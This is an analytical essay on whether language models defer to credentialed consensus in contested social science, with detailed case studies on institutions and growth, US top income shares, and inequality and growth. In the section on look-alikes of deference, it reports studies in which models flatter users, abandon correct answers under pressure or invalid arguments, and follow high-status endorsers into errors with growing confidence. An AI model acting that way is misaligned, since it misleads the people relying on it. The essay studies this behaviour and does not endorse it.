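# Language models and credentialed consensus in unsettled social science

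## What it means for a model to defer to credentialed consensus

People often ask large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, what economists, political scientists and sociologists have found. Researchers agree on some of these questions but have argued about others for decades, and on those even the leading view at prestigious universities is still disputed. *Credentialed consensus* is the position that most scholars at prestigious institutions or in prestigious journals hold, whether or not the evidence settles the question. A model *defers* to this consensus when it adopts the position because of who holds it rather than because of the evidence for it. A model that does this may present a disputed view as an established finding.

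Consider an invented case in which economic historians disagree about whether public libraries raised wages in the towns that built them. In a survey of the field, 70% say yes, 20% are uncertain and 10% say no. The yes camp includes most scholars at the leading departments. Its main evidence is that wages rose faster in towns that opened a library than in similar towns that did not. The no camp replies that towns already growing richer were the ones that could afford a library, and it has published payroll records showing that wages in these towns began to rise faster before the libraries opened. The uncertain scholars think too few payroll records survive to settle the question.

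If a user asks whether public libraries raised wages in the towns that built them, a model could simply say yes, give each side a paragraph and conclude that scholars are divided, or report how specialists split. The last answer would say that about seven in ten specialists answer yes because of the town comparison, one in ten answer no because wages had started climbing earlier, and the rest find the records too thin. A simple yes would leave out the dispute, and giving each side equal space would make the field seem evenly divided when yes outnumbers no by about seven to one. Reporting the split avoids both problems, but it is the easiest answer to get wrong in detail because both the proportions and the reasons have to be accurate.

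### Settled, contested, minority and fringe

The library question is a *contested question*, meaning an empirical question on which competent scholars who know the evidence still disagree. It would become a *settled question* if the evidence grew strong and informed scholars, including former critics, came to agree. Whether critics changed their minds after examining evidence such as new payrolls matters more than the percentage of scholars who agree, since a field could reach 95% agreement without settling the question if the doubters retired and no department replaced them.

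The 10% who say no hold a *minority scholarly view*. They publish data and arguments that others in the field answer. A *fringe claim* contradicts strong evidence and has no defence that engages with that evidence. An example is the claim that libraries impoverished every town that built one, and that every ledger showing otherwise is a forgery. The number of believers does not distinguish the two, since a single researcher with a good dataset can hold a minority scholarly view and a million people can believe a fringe claim.

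*Calibration* is the match between how confident a model says it is and how often it is right. If a model answers "almost certainly yes" to a hundred questions like the one about libraries and is right about eighty, it is usually correct but overconfident. The right level of confidence depends on how scholars reached their views as well as how many agree, so a survey in which 70% say yes doesn't automatically justify 70% confidence. Seventy scholars who had each worked through a different archive would justify much more confidence than seventy who had all learned the answer from the same textbook.

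Deference is harder to define than the other terms because it concerns the reason for an answer, and a model can give the same flat yes for different reasons. Philosophers also disagree about how far anyone should defer. On the pre-emption view, an authority's belief replaces one's own reasons for and against a claim. On the total-evidence view, one weighs that belief together with those reasons. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) takes the total-evidence view of how people should treat AI output. In the library example, pre-emption leads to the flat yes, while the total-evidence view gives some weight to both the seven in ten and the payroll records.

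Giving weight to researchers' standing can be reasonable. *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026) points out that scientists cannot test everything a claim depends on, and they rely on reputation for most of what lies outside their own field. Deference becomes a problem when a model bases its answer on reputation instead of the payroll records.

### Three standards for an answer

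Someone who complains that a model got the library question wrong could mean any of three things. The answer may be false about whether libraries raised wages. It may not reflect how scholarly opinion is distributed. Or it may not reflect how well the surviving records support each position. These three standards agree often enough that it is easy to forget they can differ.

Suppose a lost archive turns up next year and proves that libraries raised wages. A model that had answered with a flat yes would have been right about wages, but it would have misdescribed the field and claimed more certainty than the records of the time could support. If the archive proves the opposite, the flat yes was false, but a report that scholars were split remains accurate because it described only what they thought and why. This is a strength of the report, but it is also slightly evasive, since an answer made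 up only of other people's opinions can never be wrong about libraries.

Opinion can also differ from the evidence. Suppose that a month after the survey closed, a team published payrolls from 2,000 towns showing no effect. A model that still reports 70% for yes describes opinion correctly but the evidence badly. In a real example from physics, *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?* (2026) describes using language models to map the literature on high-temperature superconductors, whose mechanism physicists still dispute. The models recovered a coherent picture of the rival explanations and how support for them shifted over time. The paper adds that such a map cannot decide between the explanations, because truth depends on fit with established facts, not on how often or how visibly a theory appears in print.

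An answer can also be true but leave out most of the subject. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, repeatedly asked leading models to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers. In ten samples they got only Euclid's proof, although mathematicians know at least 200. The parallel with social science is imperfect, since all the proofs are valid and the camps in the library dispute cannot all be right. The idea of *coverage*, the share of the defensible positions on a question that an answer includes, still applies. It has to be paired with *validity*, the share of the positions in an answer that are defensible.

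The companies that build the models have written rules that mix these standards. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, told the assistant to give views attention in proportion to their "level of acceptance and evidential support". In the library case as first described, acceptance and evidence may well favor the same view. After the 2,000-town study they favor different views, and the wording doesn't specify which should take priority.

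Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) gives more weight to evidence. It calls for confidence that follows evidence and sound reasoning, even where this conflicts with official scientific bodies. Opinion still matters on political and social topics, however, where the model should try to represent several perspectives if empirical or moral consensus is lacking.

Neither company wants its models to give opposing views equal time automatically. An earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec warned against "false neutrality" where no valid opposing view exists, and Anthropic considers it dishonest to give a deliberately vague answer to avoid controversy. OpenAI has since reorganised the Model Spec around five values, as *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced on 29 October 2026. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compared the versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*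 (2026) and found the new one similar to the old in philosophy and in practice.

### How a model comes to have an answer

A model begins as a *base model*, which developers train only to predict text. The training program feeds it a passage, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next, and the program adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The penalty at each step is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token. Averaged over many similar passages, this penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If 90 in every 100 passages about libraries and wages continue with the claim that wages rose, training pushes the prediction towards 90%, even though only 70% of scholars believe it. A textbook sentence that hundreds of websites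 paraphrase counts hundreds of times, while the article with the payroll records may count only once. For the same reason, *Large language models eroding science understanding* warns that a shift in the balance of online discussion about contested science could change models' answers without anyone intervening.

Base models can still learn a good deal about disputes. When a question is open, scholars hedge, reply to critics and cite the other side, and a model has to reflect those patterns to predict such text well. The superconductivity result suggests that much of this structure is recoverable. But models learn it as a by-product of predicting text, and the text has no labels showing which questions are settled.

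*Post-training* then turns the base model into an assistant, using examples, ratings and written rules. People write example answers for the model to imitate. Raters, human or automated, compare answers, and training shifts the model towards the kind they prefer. A rater who is not an economic historian can judge which of the three library answers is clearest, but not whether "seven in ten" is right. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the result, which gives training a firmer basis than a rater's preference, but the library question can't be checked this way. Under the written rules, a model should treat contested and settled questions differently, but it has to work out which is which. The example answers can make this harder. When the user in OpenAI's 2025 text asks whether taxes on the wealthy should rise, the approved answer has a paragraph on revenue and fairness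 and another on discouraged investment and capital flight, with no indication of how large economists find either effect. Presenting both sides equally suits the part of the question that depends on values, but the answer treats the size of the effect on investment the same way, although that is an empirical matter.

### Telling deference from its look-alikes

A model that answers yes about the libraries may be deferring to the leading departments. It may also have a political lean, if libraries appeal to people who favour public spending and the model tends to side with them. Kirsten and colleagues note that people often see leading models as politically skewed, but they separate the question of which groups a model represents from the question of how much of the available knowledge it passes on. A model could be perfectly balanced between left and right and still omit the uncertain 20%,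 because their complaint about missing payrolls is not partisan.

The model may also be flattering the user, who may have mentioned being a librarian. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy. *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (Tang and Lin, 2026) reviews earlier work on it, including studies of models that shift towards what the user seems to prefer, or that abandon correct answers under pressure even when the opposing argument is invalid.

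A model's answer may also match the majority view because both rest on the same good evidence. This explanation is the hardest to rule out. If prestigious majorities are usually right, a model that weighed evidence perfectly would agree with them most of the time, so a high rate of agreement with leading scholars is not by itself a sign of deference.

Wording cannot settle the matter either. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) includes an audit that defines overconfidence as stating debated claims as settled fact without any hedging, and tests whether a model does this in more than 33% of its answers. By this definition, the flat yes is overconfident under all four explanations. "Libraries probably raised wages" would pass, though it doesn't mention the split or the reasons for it.

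An experiment can separate the explanations by changing one thing and keeping the rest fixed. To test for deference, it changes the *source label*, the words in a prompt that identify who made a claim, such as a university, a title or a newspaper. OpenAI's 2025 rules contain a small version of this test, in which the same proof of Pythagoras's theorem must get the same score whether the student is called Mike or Maria.

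| Explanation for the "yes" | What to change | What the answer should then do |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | Credit the same argument to a leading university, then to an unknown author | Move with the label |
| Political lean | Ask about other findings, including some where the credentialed majority holds the view that the favoured side dislikes | Follow the side and abandon the majority |
| Flattery | Change the opinion that the user expresses | Move with the user |
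| Belief based on evidence | Supply payroll records that point the other way, from equally eminent authors | Move with the records |

More than one explanation can be true at once, and careless tests don't separate them. For example, the prompt "I am a professor at Harvard and I think libraries raised wages" changes both the source label and the user's opinion.

Tang and Lin's experiment comes closest to isolating deference. They gave models yes-or-no questions from medicine, science and contract law, each with an excerpt that usually contained the evidence needed to answer it. After a model's first answer, another assistant disagreed, either anonymously or as a specialist in the domain. In the strictest version, the anonymous assistant and the specialist gave the same two-sentence argument, so only the description of the source could account for a difference in the models' responses. The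 specialist label still had a modest effect, raising the rate at which models went against their first answer by 4.4 to 5.6 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. For four newer models, the pooled increase was 2.0 points, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 3.3.

A defender of the total-evidence view could reply that a specialist's word is evidence, and that a model should adjust a little in response. Whether adjusting helps depends on which answers change. If a fraction *a* of the first answers is right, switching raises accuracy only when the model switches its wrong answers more than *a*/(1 − *a*) times as often as its right ones. At 90% initial accuracy, that means more than nine times as often. When the dissenter gave no argument, the specialist label lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by 5.2 points relative to anonymous dissent and raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's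 by 2.4 points. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) supports the defender less, because its models followed an endorsed answer more readily as the endorser rose from student to professor or board-certified physician, whether the endorsement was correct or misleading. They also grew more confident in the errors that high-ranking endorsers led them to make.

The questions in these experiments all had known answers. On a contested question in social science, swapping labels can show that prestige changed the answer, but not whether the change brought it closer to the truth. The experiments also put the prestigious source in the prompt, where a researcher can remove it. A model's unqualified yes about the libraries might instead come from hundreds of paraphrased textbook sentences in its training data, none attributed to a professor, which would leave the researcher no label to swap.

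## Disputed findings on institutions, growth and inequality

In the library example, the camps interpret the same sparse payroll records differently. In many real economic disputes, researchers likewise share a question, and often a dataset, but disagree about how to fill the gaps in the data. This is roughly true of the disputes over why some former colonies are rich, how far the richest Americans have pulled away from everyone else, and whether inequality slows growth. In each of them, someone could repeat a famous paper accurately and still misdescribe what economists know.

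### Do institutions cause growth?

Economists use "institutions" to mean the rules under which people own, trade and govern, such as courts, property law and limits on rulers. Countries with secure property rights are much richer than countries without them, but the correlation alone doesn't show why. In *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (2001), Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson noted that rich countries can afford better courts, that something else may improve both courts and incomes, and that analysts may rate a country's institutions more favorably when they know it is prosperous.

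To get around this, they looked for an *instrument*, a variable that affects income only through its effect on institutions, and chose the death rates of Europeans in the colonies. Settlers came in large numbers to places where they could expect to survive, and demanded the legal protections they had at home. Where disease killed them, colonial powers tended to set up what the article calls extractive states, such as the Belgian Congo, which had few checks on government and existed mainly to ship wealth out. Both kinds of regime outlasted independence. If all this is right, death rates from the seventeenth to nineteenth centuries should predict how safe property was in the 1990s.

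Some historical evidence supports the early links in the chain. Europeans knew about the death rates and acted on them. The Pilgrims rejected Guyana because of its mortality, and in 1785 a British committee judged an island up the Gambia River too deadly even for convicts, who went to Australia instead.

The data cover 64 former colonies. The measure of institutions is a commercial risk-rating firm's score for protection against government expropriation, which runs from 0 to 10, averaged over 1985 to 1995. The measure of income is the logarithm of GDP per person in 1995. Most of the deaths are those of soldiers, and some are those of bishops.

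A rough version of the calculation needs only four averages. The average property score is 7.9 in the quarter of colonies where the fewest Europeans died and 5.9 in the quarter where the most died, a gap of 2.0 points. Average log income is 8.9 in the first group and 7.2 in the second, a gap of 1.7, so the first group is about five and a half times as rich. If mortality affects income only through institutions, the 2.0-point gap in scores accounts for the whole gap in log income, and each point raises log income by about 0.85.

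The full method, two-stage least squares, does the same thing with all 64 countries. The first stage estimates how much the property score falls as log mortality rises, which is 0.61 points per unit. The second stage estimates how much income changes with the part of the score that mortality predicts. With a single instrument the result is a ratio:

effect of institutions on income = (effect of mortality on income) ÷ (effect of mortality on institutions)

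The estimated effect of the institutions score on income is 0.94, with a standard error of 0.16, compared with 0.52 from an ordinary regression. By the higher estimate, giving Nigeria Chile's institutions could eventually raise its income as much as sevenfold. Chile's income was actually about eleven times Nigeria's. Acemoglu and colleagues attribute the difference between the two estimates to measurement error in the score, which pulls an ordinary regression estimate towards zero. But 0.94 would also be too high if mortality lowered incomes other than through institutions.

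Malaria is the obvious candidate for such a route, because it might have kept tropical countries poor directly. The authors respond that malaria and yellow fever, the main killers of Europeans, were much less dangerous to adults who had grown up with them. In Bengal and Madras, local troops in the British army died at 11 and 13 per thousand a year, while British troops there died at between 70 and 170. Controlling for malaria lowers the estimate from 0.94 to 0.69, which is still statistically significant. However, excluding African countries lowers it to 0.58, not far above the ordinary regression estimate, and among African countries alone the effect of the main property score is no longer significant.

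#### The quarrel over the death rates

In a comment also titled *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development*, Albouy (2012) checked the mortality figures one by one without challenging the broad theory. Only 28 of the 64 countries have a rate from inside their own borders. The original paper gave the other 36 a rate from a place judged to have a similar disease environment. French campaigns in western Mali, for instance, supply one rate for Mali, a second for Niger, and a third for Burkina Faso, Cameroon, Gabon, Angola and Uganda. Albouy traces these assignments to a misreading of Mali's changing colonial names. The rates for 16 Latin American countries come from 19 deaths among bishops, multiplied by 4.25 to match the losses of French soldiers in Mexico.

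His other complaint is that the data mix death rates from soldiers on campaign with rates from soldiers in barracks. Troops on campaign had worse water, food and shelter, and died far more often of typhoid and other digestive diseases. The United States and Canada have barracks rates of 15 and 16.1 per thousand, while campaign rates are more common for countries that later had low incomes and insecure property rights. Some of the correlation between death rates and bad institutions may therefore reflect whether the soldiers were on campaign. Hong Kong's rate of 14.9 comes from a force that was fighting 1,200 miles away near Beijing, whereas British soldiers stationed in Hong Kong in the 1840s died at a rate of 285 per thousand.

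Albouy then re-estimated the first stage, the link between mortality and the property score:

| Data | Effect of log mortality (standard error) | Same, controlling for latitude |
|---|---|---|
| Original 64 countries, allowing for shared rates | −0.61 (0.17) | −0.52 (0.19) |
| Only the 28 countries with their own rates | −0.59 (0.19) | −0.42 (0.22) |
| All 64, controlling for campaign and labourer rates | −0.45 (0.18) | −0.39 (0.20) |
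| Both changes | −0.35 (0.22) | −0.21 (0.25) |
| Both changes, plus new rates from the original authors (34 countries) | −0.41 (0.20) | −0.30 (0.21) |

Dropping the borrowed rates barely changes the headline coefficient. The link weakens badly only when Albouy also controls for the type of soldier or for geography, and by then he has discarded more than half the sample. But with both changes, the 95% confidence interval for the link runs from about −0.78 to 0.08, which includes zero. The link is the denominator of the ratio above, and dividing by a number that may be zero can produce almost any answer, a problem statisticians call a weak instrument. Albouy finds that the corrected confidence intervals for the effect of institutions are often infinite.

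Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson replied in the same issue of the *American Economic Review*. They refused to drop the 36 countries because they thought the historical record documented European mortality there well enough, and they defended their assignments country by country. They also attributed Albouy's weak results in the smaller sample to Gambia, where soldiers died at an extreme rate but the modern property score is fairly good. Removing Gambia or capping the highest death rates gives an estimate close to the original. Albouy had already criticised an earlier version of the cap as an ad hoc adjustment that erases much of the variation within Africa. Neither side could point to better records that would settle the matter.

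In *Seeking Scientific Consensus*, Buchner, Rose and colleagues (2026) asked specialists to judge the exchange. Their 352 respondents were mostly economists who had cited one of the papers or closely related work. Each read neutral summaries of the article, the comment and the reply, then chose a position from −10 (full agreement with the original authors) to +10 (full agreement with Albouy). About 38% leaned towards the original authors, 51% towards Albouy, and 11% were neutral. The average was 0.76, slightly towards Albouy, but responses varied very widely.

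The same respondents strongly agreed with the broad claim that institutions matter for development. A short answer can easily blur this distinction. It is fair to summarize the survey as "economists agree that institutions matter", but not as "economists have shown with settler mortality that institutions cause most of the gap".

Only 10.2% of the people invited to the survey on the basis of citations or authorship took part, and critics may have been more likely to respond. But the sample does not look like a group of outsiders, and neither side clearly had more support among more prestigious respondents. Those with a publication in a top-five journal were less convinced by the original article and by the reply, while those with more citations were less convinced by Albouy, and the estimates were imprecise.

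The original article is much more visible than Albouy's comment. When Buchner and colleagues built their mailing list, they found 2,493 corresponding authors who had cited the original and 58 who had cited the comment. Respondents also knew the original much better. Training on the published literature would therefore expose a language model to the 2001 result far more often than to the objection, even though specialists who read about both lean slightly towards the objection.

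#### Schooling, disease and ideas

Even if the death rates were accurate, the instrument would have a problem, because settlers brought education as well as institutions. Glaeser, La Porta and colleagues (2004) argue in *Do Institutions Cause Growth?* that human capital, meaning people's education and skills, is a more basic source of growth than institutions. Low mortality could have made a colony rich through its schools, and the instrument can't separate that effect from the effect of institutions.

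Glaeser and colleagues also object to the usual scores for institutions. A dictator who chooses not to seize investors' property gets a good rating for protection against expropriation, even though nothing prevents him from seizing it later. They argue that poor countries often escape poverty through good policies under dictators and improve their political institutions afterwards. Their main example is postwar East Asia. The 2001 article opens with the two Koreas as plain evidence that institutions matter, but Glaeser and colleagues can accept that South Korea had better policies than North Korea while denying that constraints on South Korea's rulers explain the difference.

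Acemoglu and Robinson answered this with Francisco Gallego in a 2014 paper, *Institutions, Human Capital, and Development*. They used the historical presence of Protestant missionaries as a source of differences in schooling and still found a large effect of institutions. That finding relies on the assumption that missionaries influenced incomes only through schools, the same kind of assumption that caused the dispute over settlers.

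Explanations based on geography start from the fact that poor countries cluster in the tropics. Jeffrey Sachs and co-authors have argued that malaria and other diseases reduce output directly, by causing ill health, early death and absence from work. In a comment on the settler-mortality study, John McArthur and Sachs accepted that institutions matter but found that geography and health matter too. Acemoglu and colleagues reran these tests and found only institutions significant. They add that malaria is partly a result of poverty, because richer and better-run places have eradicated it. They also point out that many tropical areas were richer and more densely settled in 1500 than the temperate areas that Europeans later colonised. This counts against any theory in which climate permanently determines a country's prospects, but less so against one in which climate matters more in some periods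 than in others.

The economic historian Joel Mokyr puts more weight on culture and ideas. Nobel Prize Outreach's *Joel Mokyr* (2025) summarises his view that innovation sustains itself only when people have scientific explanations for why innovations work and society is open to new ideas. UChicago News' *What a thousand years of economic history reveals about modern growth* reports his argument that Europe and China both had lively intellectual communities, but that Europe's guilds, universities and self-governing cities let strangers cooperate and challenge authority, while Chinese thinkers were less inclined to overturn what they had inherited. Guilds and universities are institutions, so Mokyr and Robinson disagree less about what mattered than about what came first. Robinson and the economist Steven Durlauf, who responded to Mokyr's lecture, stressed how hard it is to draw clear conclusions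 over so many centuries. Inside Story describes Mokyr's exchange with Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, who wrote the settler-mortality paper, as a dialogue that has lasted decades.

Researchers have moved away from comparing 64 countries at once. Fenske, Gupta and Mukhopadhyay, reviewing work on colonial legacies, describe a shift towards detailed spatial data and outcomes other than property rights. One study they cite found that Indian districts Britain had ruled indirectly, as princely states, later had better access to schools, health facilities and roads than districts it had ruled directly. Comparisons within one country are easier to believe because they hold national laws and much of the culture constant, but they don't show how much of the gap between Nigeria and Chile institutions explain.

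#### What two Nobel prizes settled

Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson won the economics Nobel in October 2024. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Press release* (2024) was fairly careful, calling the institutions that Europeans introduced during colonisation "one explanation" for differences in prosperity. The presentation speech went further, citing "solid evidence for a causal effect" on long-run prosperity. The survey of specialists had closed in May, so it can't show whether the prize changed anyone's mind, but the committee produced no new data on settler mortality, such as death rates for Angola. The prize also rewarded theoretical work on why rulers can't credibly promise reform and why they sometimes concede democracy, and this work doesn't depend on the mortality data.

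A year later Mokyr received half of the 2025 prize. Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt shared the other half for their theory of creative destruction, in which firms grow by inventing products that put older firms out of business. The citation in the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Press release* (2025) reads "for having explained innovation-driven economic growth". Conversable Economist's *A Nobel for the Economics of Technology* (2025) called the winners fully deserving but described the word "explained" as an overstatement.

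The two prizes, awarded a year apart, recognized first work that explains prosperity by institutions and then work that explains it by ideas and innovation. The awards don't really conflict, because the two bodies of work answer somewhat different questions. The 2001 article is about why some former colonies ended up poorer than others, while Mokyr asks why growth began after centuries of stagnation and then didn't stop. The prizes are good evidence that economists consider both bodies of work important, but they aren't rulings on what explains prosperity. For the specific estimate of 0.94, a better guide to opinion in 2026 may be the economist Jón Steinsson, who still teaches the settler-mortality paper to graduate students. According to DeLong (2026), in *Contemporary Governance & Contemporary Prosperity & Past Settler Colonialism & Its Ilk*, he does so because the paper is "both incredibly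 strong and incredibly weak".

### How far have US top incomes risen?

The dispute over American inequality is about what share of national income goes to the richest 1%. Answering that doesn't require an instrumental variable, but it is still difficult because tax returns capture only about three-fifths of national income. They leave out most employer health insurance, the profits that companies retain, much of the income building up inside pension funds, and whatever people hide from the tax authorities. Researchers have to decide who received this missing income.

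Thomas Piketty and Emmanuel Saez produced the best-known early series in 2003, using tax returns. With Gabriel Zucman, they extended it to all national income in *Distributional National Accounts* (2018). By their estimates, the top 1%'s share of pre-tax income rose from about 12% in the early 1980s to about 20% in 2014, while the average pre-tax income of the bottom half of adults stayed at around $16,000 a year after inflation. After taxes and transfers, the rise was smaller, and the top 1% received about 16% of income in 2014.

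Gerald Auten and David Splinter, economists at the US Treasury and at Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation, used similar tax records and also tried to allocate all national income. In *Income Inequality in the United States* (2024), they estimated that the top 1% received about 11% of pre-tax income in 1962 and 14% in 2019. After taxes and transfers, the top 1%'s share was almost unchanged, at just under 9% in both years by their estimate.

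Part of the contrast comes from the choice of dates. Top shares dipped in the 1970s, so either series shows a bigger rise when measured from around 1980 than from 1962. But most of the contrast comes from how each team allocates the income missing from tax returns.

Estimates of the top 1%'s income share depend heavily on how researchers allocate unreported income. Piketty, Saez and Zucman assume broadly that people hide business income in proportion to what they report, so they assign more hidden profit to those who declare large profits. Auten and Splinter rely on random audits by the tax authority, which often catch people who declared little or nothing. Many of these people move to the middle of the distribution once auditors add the missing income. If hidden income were 5% of national income, allocating a quarter of it to the top 1% would add 1.25 percentage points to the group's share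 of national income, while allocating a twentieth would add only 0.25.

Piketty, Saez and Zucman reply that Auten and Splinter assign too much of the hidden income to people outside the top. They also say the Auten and Splinter figures imply that untaxed income became more evenly spread over decades in which taxed income and wealth became more concentrated, which they find implausible. John Guyton and co-authors, in *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (2021), showed that random audits miss much of the evasion that runs through offshore accounts and complicated partnerships, which the very rich use most. Zucman is one of those co-authors, but so are researchers at the tax authority. Auten and Splinter answer that their method adjusts for income that auditors fail to detect, and that a proportional rule ignores what the audits found about who misreports.

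Both teams add cash benefits and public health insurance to after-tax income, and they agree that these have grown and go largely to people outside the top. They disagree about how to allocate government spending that has no obvious recipient, such as defence, policing and much of education. Piketty, Saez and Zucman allocate it in proportion to disposable income, so a household with ten times the income is assigned ten times as much defence spending. Auten and Splinter allocate half of it equally per person, which raises the share of the poor and lowers that of the rich. No fact about who consumes a service like defence could show which rule is correct.

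Auten and Splinter estimate that the tax system has become more progressive since the 1960s. Very few people paid the top statutory rate of 91% at that time, and tax credits have since cut what poorer families owe. Piketty, Saez and Zucman emphasise the decline of corporate and estate taxes, which were borne mostly by the rich.

Changes in family structure and tax law explain more of the gap with the original 2003 series. Marriage has declined most among people with lower incomes, so their households file more tax returns and the top 1% of returns covers more people. The tax reform of 1986 encouraged many businesses to move their profits from corporate returns to their owners' personal returns, so some existing income suddenly appeared in the personal tax data. Auten and Splinter correct for both changes. Piketty, Saez and Zucman's later work addresses much of both problems by splitting couples'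 income and counting retained corporate profits throughout.

Neither team has adopted the other's treatment of missing income, and both sets of estimates remain in use. Estimates by the Congressional Budget Office, which ranks households in its own way, fall between them. I would not average the two series, because the gap comes from particular assumptions that a reader can inspect, not from random error.

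### Does inequality slow growth?

Inequality could plausibly slow growth, because poor families can't borrow to educate their children or because resentment leads to unrest and erratic policy. It could also plausibly speed growth up, because the rich save and invest more or because large rewards encourage effort and risk-taking. Some of these effects would appear within a few years and others only over a generation, so whether inequality helps or hurts growth could depend on the period measured.

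Researchers usually measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, where everyone has the same income, to 100, where one person has all of it. In the early 1990s, several studies compared countries and found that the more unequal ones later grew more slowly. But unequal countries differ from equal ones in many other ways, including their history, politics and how well they measure income.

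Kristin Forbes tried to remove those differences in *A Reassessment of the Relationship between Inequality and Growth* (2000). She followed 45 countries over five-year periods between 1966 and 1995 and compared each country with itself at other times, which removed the effects of its permanent characteristics. The relationship changed from negative to positive, and a rise of ten Gini points was associated with growth about 1.3 percentage points a year faster over the next five years. Forbes limited this finding to the short and medium term.

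In *Inequality and Growth in a Panel of Countries* (2000), Robert Barro included differences between countries in his comparison and looked at ten-year periods. He found little overall relationship between inequality and growth. Inequality seemed to hold back growth in countries with incomes below roughly $2,000 per person (in 1985 dollars) and to encourage it in richer ones.

About fifteen years later, Jonathan Ostry, Andrew Berg and Charalambos Tsangarides of the International Monetary Fund firmly concluded that inequality slows growth. Their *Redistribution, Inequality, and Growth* (2014) measured inequality after taxes and transfers, and estimated that a rise of five Gini points would cut annual growth by about half a percentage point. They also found that redistribution did little harm to growth unless it was extreme.

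The main difficulty with Forbes's approach is that a country's Gini changes slowly and the surveys behind it are poor. If true Ginis vary by 10 points between countries but only 3 points within a country over time, and the typical measurement error is also 3 points, then about 92% of the measured variance between countries is real (100/(100 + 9)), compared with 50% of the variance within a country (9/(9 + 9)). Removing permanent differences between countries eliminates one source of bias, but it also discards most of the reliable information.

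Ostry, Berg and Tsangarides used a method that recovers some of this information by treating countries' own past values as instruments. Aart Kraay of the World Bank examined this method in *Weak Instruments in Growth Regressions* (2015), which revisits four studies that had reported significant harm from inequality, including theirs. He found that the past values predict inequality too weakly, the same fault Albouy had found in the settler-mortality estimates. Once Kraay allowed for this, the plausible effects of inequality on growth ranged from large and negative to large and positive. He concluded that these studies support no strong claim in either direction, which leaves open the possibility that inequality does harm growth.

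Pooling the studies doesn't settle how inequality affects growth, because an average across all of them would mostly reflect how many researchers chose each method. In *A Meta-Analytic Reassessment of the Effects of Inequality on Growth* (2016), Pedro Neves, Óscar Afonso and Sandra Silva pooled work published between 1994 and 2014. They found signs that journals favour statistically significant results. Comparisons between countries gave more negative estimates than studies that follow countries over time, and the harm looked greater in poorer countries. The last pattern agrees with Barro's result and is probably the most useful thing to tell someone who asks.

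| Dispute | What is agreed | What is not | A fair two-sentence answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do institutions cause growth? | Institutions matter for development | How much they matter beside schooling, geography and culture, and whether settler mortality can measure it | Most specialists think that secure property rights and limits on rulers help countries grow, but they disagree about how much. The most famous estimate relies on patchy colonial death rates, and in a 2024 survey 38% of experts sided with its authors and 51% with their main critic. |
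| How far have US top incomes risen? | The top 1%'s pre-tax share has risen since about 1980, and transfers have grown | The size of the rise, and whether much of it survives taxes and transfers | Leading estimates put the top 1%'s recent share of pre-tax income at about 14% or about 20%, and both show a rise since 1980. They differ mainly over who receives income missing from tax returns, and one team finds almost no change since the early 1960s after taxes and transfers. |
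| Does inequality slow growth? | Results depend heavily on the method, the period and the countries | The sign and size of the average effect | Economists have found negative, positive and negligible effects, and the data are too weak to establish a general rule. The evidence for harm is somewhat stronger in poorer countries. |

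## When agreement among credentialed scholars is good evidence

People who ask what economists think usually do so because they can't settle the question themselves. The argument for deferring to the credentialed consensus starts from that position, and it has three premises:

- Specialists know more than outsiders about the questions in their field.
- Different specialists make different mistakes, which partly cancel, so a view that most of them share is more reliable than one specialist's view.
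- Outsiders can't check the work for themselves.

If all of this is true, an outsider who wants true beliefs should adopt the majority view. It is true often enough to make deference a sensible default. On contested questions in social science, the weakest of these claims is that scholars' mistakes cancel out.

### Knowing more and being right

An economic historian plainly knows more about colonial death rates than a passer-by does. The argument needs something stronger, which is that on a disputed question the historian is more likely to be right than wrong. The Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 shows why. Suppose *n* people (an odd number) vote on a yes-or-no question, each is right with probability *p*, and their mistakes are independent. Then

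P(majority is right) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every *k* greater than *n*/2

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* voters from *n*. If *p* is 0.6, a majority of 11 voters is right about 75% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%. If *p* is 0.4, the majority of 101 is right only about 2% of the time. Adding voters amplifies whatever tendency they already have.

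To judge whether *p* is above one half, a layperson can use the five kinds of evidence listed in Alvin Goldman's *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). They are the arguments that rival experts give, the agreement of further experts, other people's assessments of the experts (including their degrees), signs of bias or interest, and track records. Goldman thinks track records may be the best of these, because someone who can't follow an astronomer's calculations can still check whether an eclipse happens when predicted.

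The study of long-run growth yields few predictions as easy to check as an eclipse, and social scientists' record on checkable predictions is humbling. Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 specialists in politics and economics for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The specialists beat undergraduates but did no better than experts forecasting outside their own fields, and simple statistical rules beat both groups of experts. Explaining the past is probably easier than forecasting, but explanations of the past can rarely be tested as cleanly, so it is harder to confirm that *p* is high.

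### How many opinions are forty opinions?

Goldman also objects to simply counting heads, using the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Once one expert, X, has endorsed a claim, the agreement of another expert, Y, multiplies the odds that the claim is true by

P(Y agrees, given that X agrees and the claim is true) ÷ P(Y agrees, given that X agrees and the claim is false)

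A scholar who blindly follows a colleague would agree whether the claim is true or false, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the agreement adds no evidence. If the scholar instead checks the archives, and would agree 90% of the time when the claim is true but only 45% of the time when it is false, their agreement doubles the odds that the claim is true.

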